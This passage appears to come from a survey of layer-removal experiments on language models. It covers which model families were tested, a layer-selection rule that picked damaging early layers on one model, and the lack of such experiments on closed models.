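Most of the models tested have between 100 million and 14 billion parameters. The main families are GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and OLMo. Larger models include a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and Ng's Qwen2-72B. Hu and colleagues made one of the more systematic comparisons, testing base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen 2.5 at each of four sizes.

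Results from one model don't always hold for another, even among open models. Su and colleagues tested a common rule that removes the block of layers that changes the direction of the residual stream least. On Qwen3.8-27B, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute in three of every four layers, the rule selected the first layers, whose removal does the most damage in other models. Even after repair with a fitted matrix, perplexity was more than twice as high as when removing the layers Su and colleagues selected.

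Published layer experiments don't cover the strongest closed models. The cipher study could include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus because it needed only their answers. Closed models may have the same mixture of redundancy, critical layers and narrow rules, but nobody outside the companies that own them can currently check.
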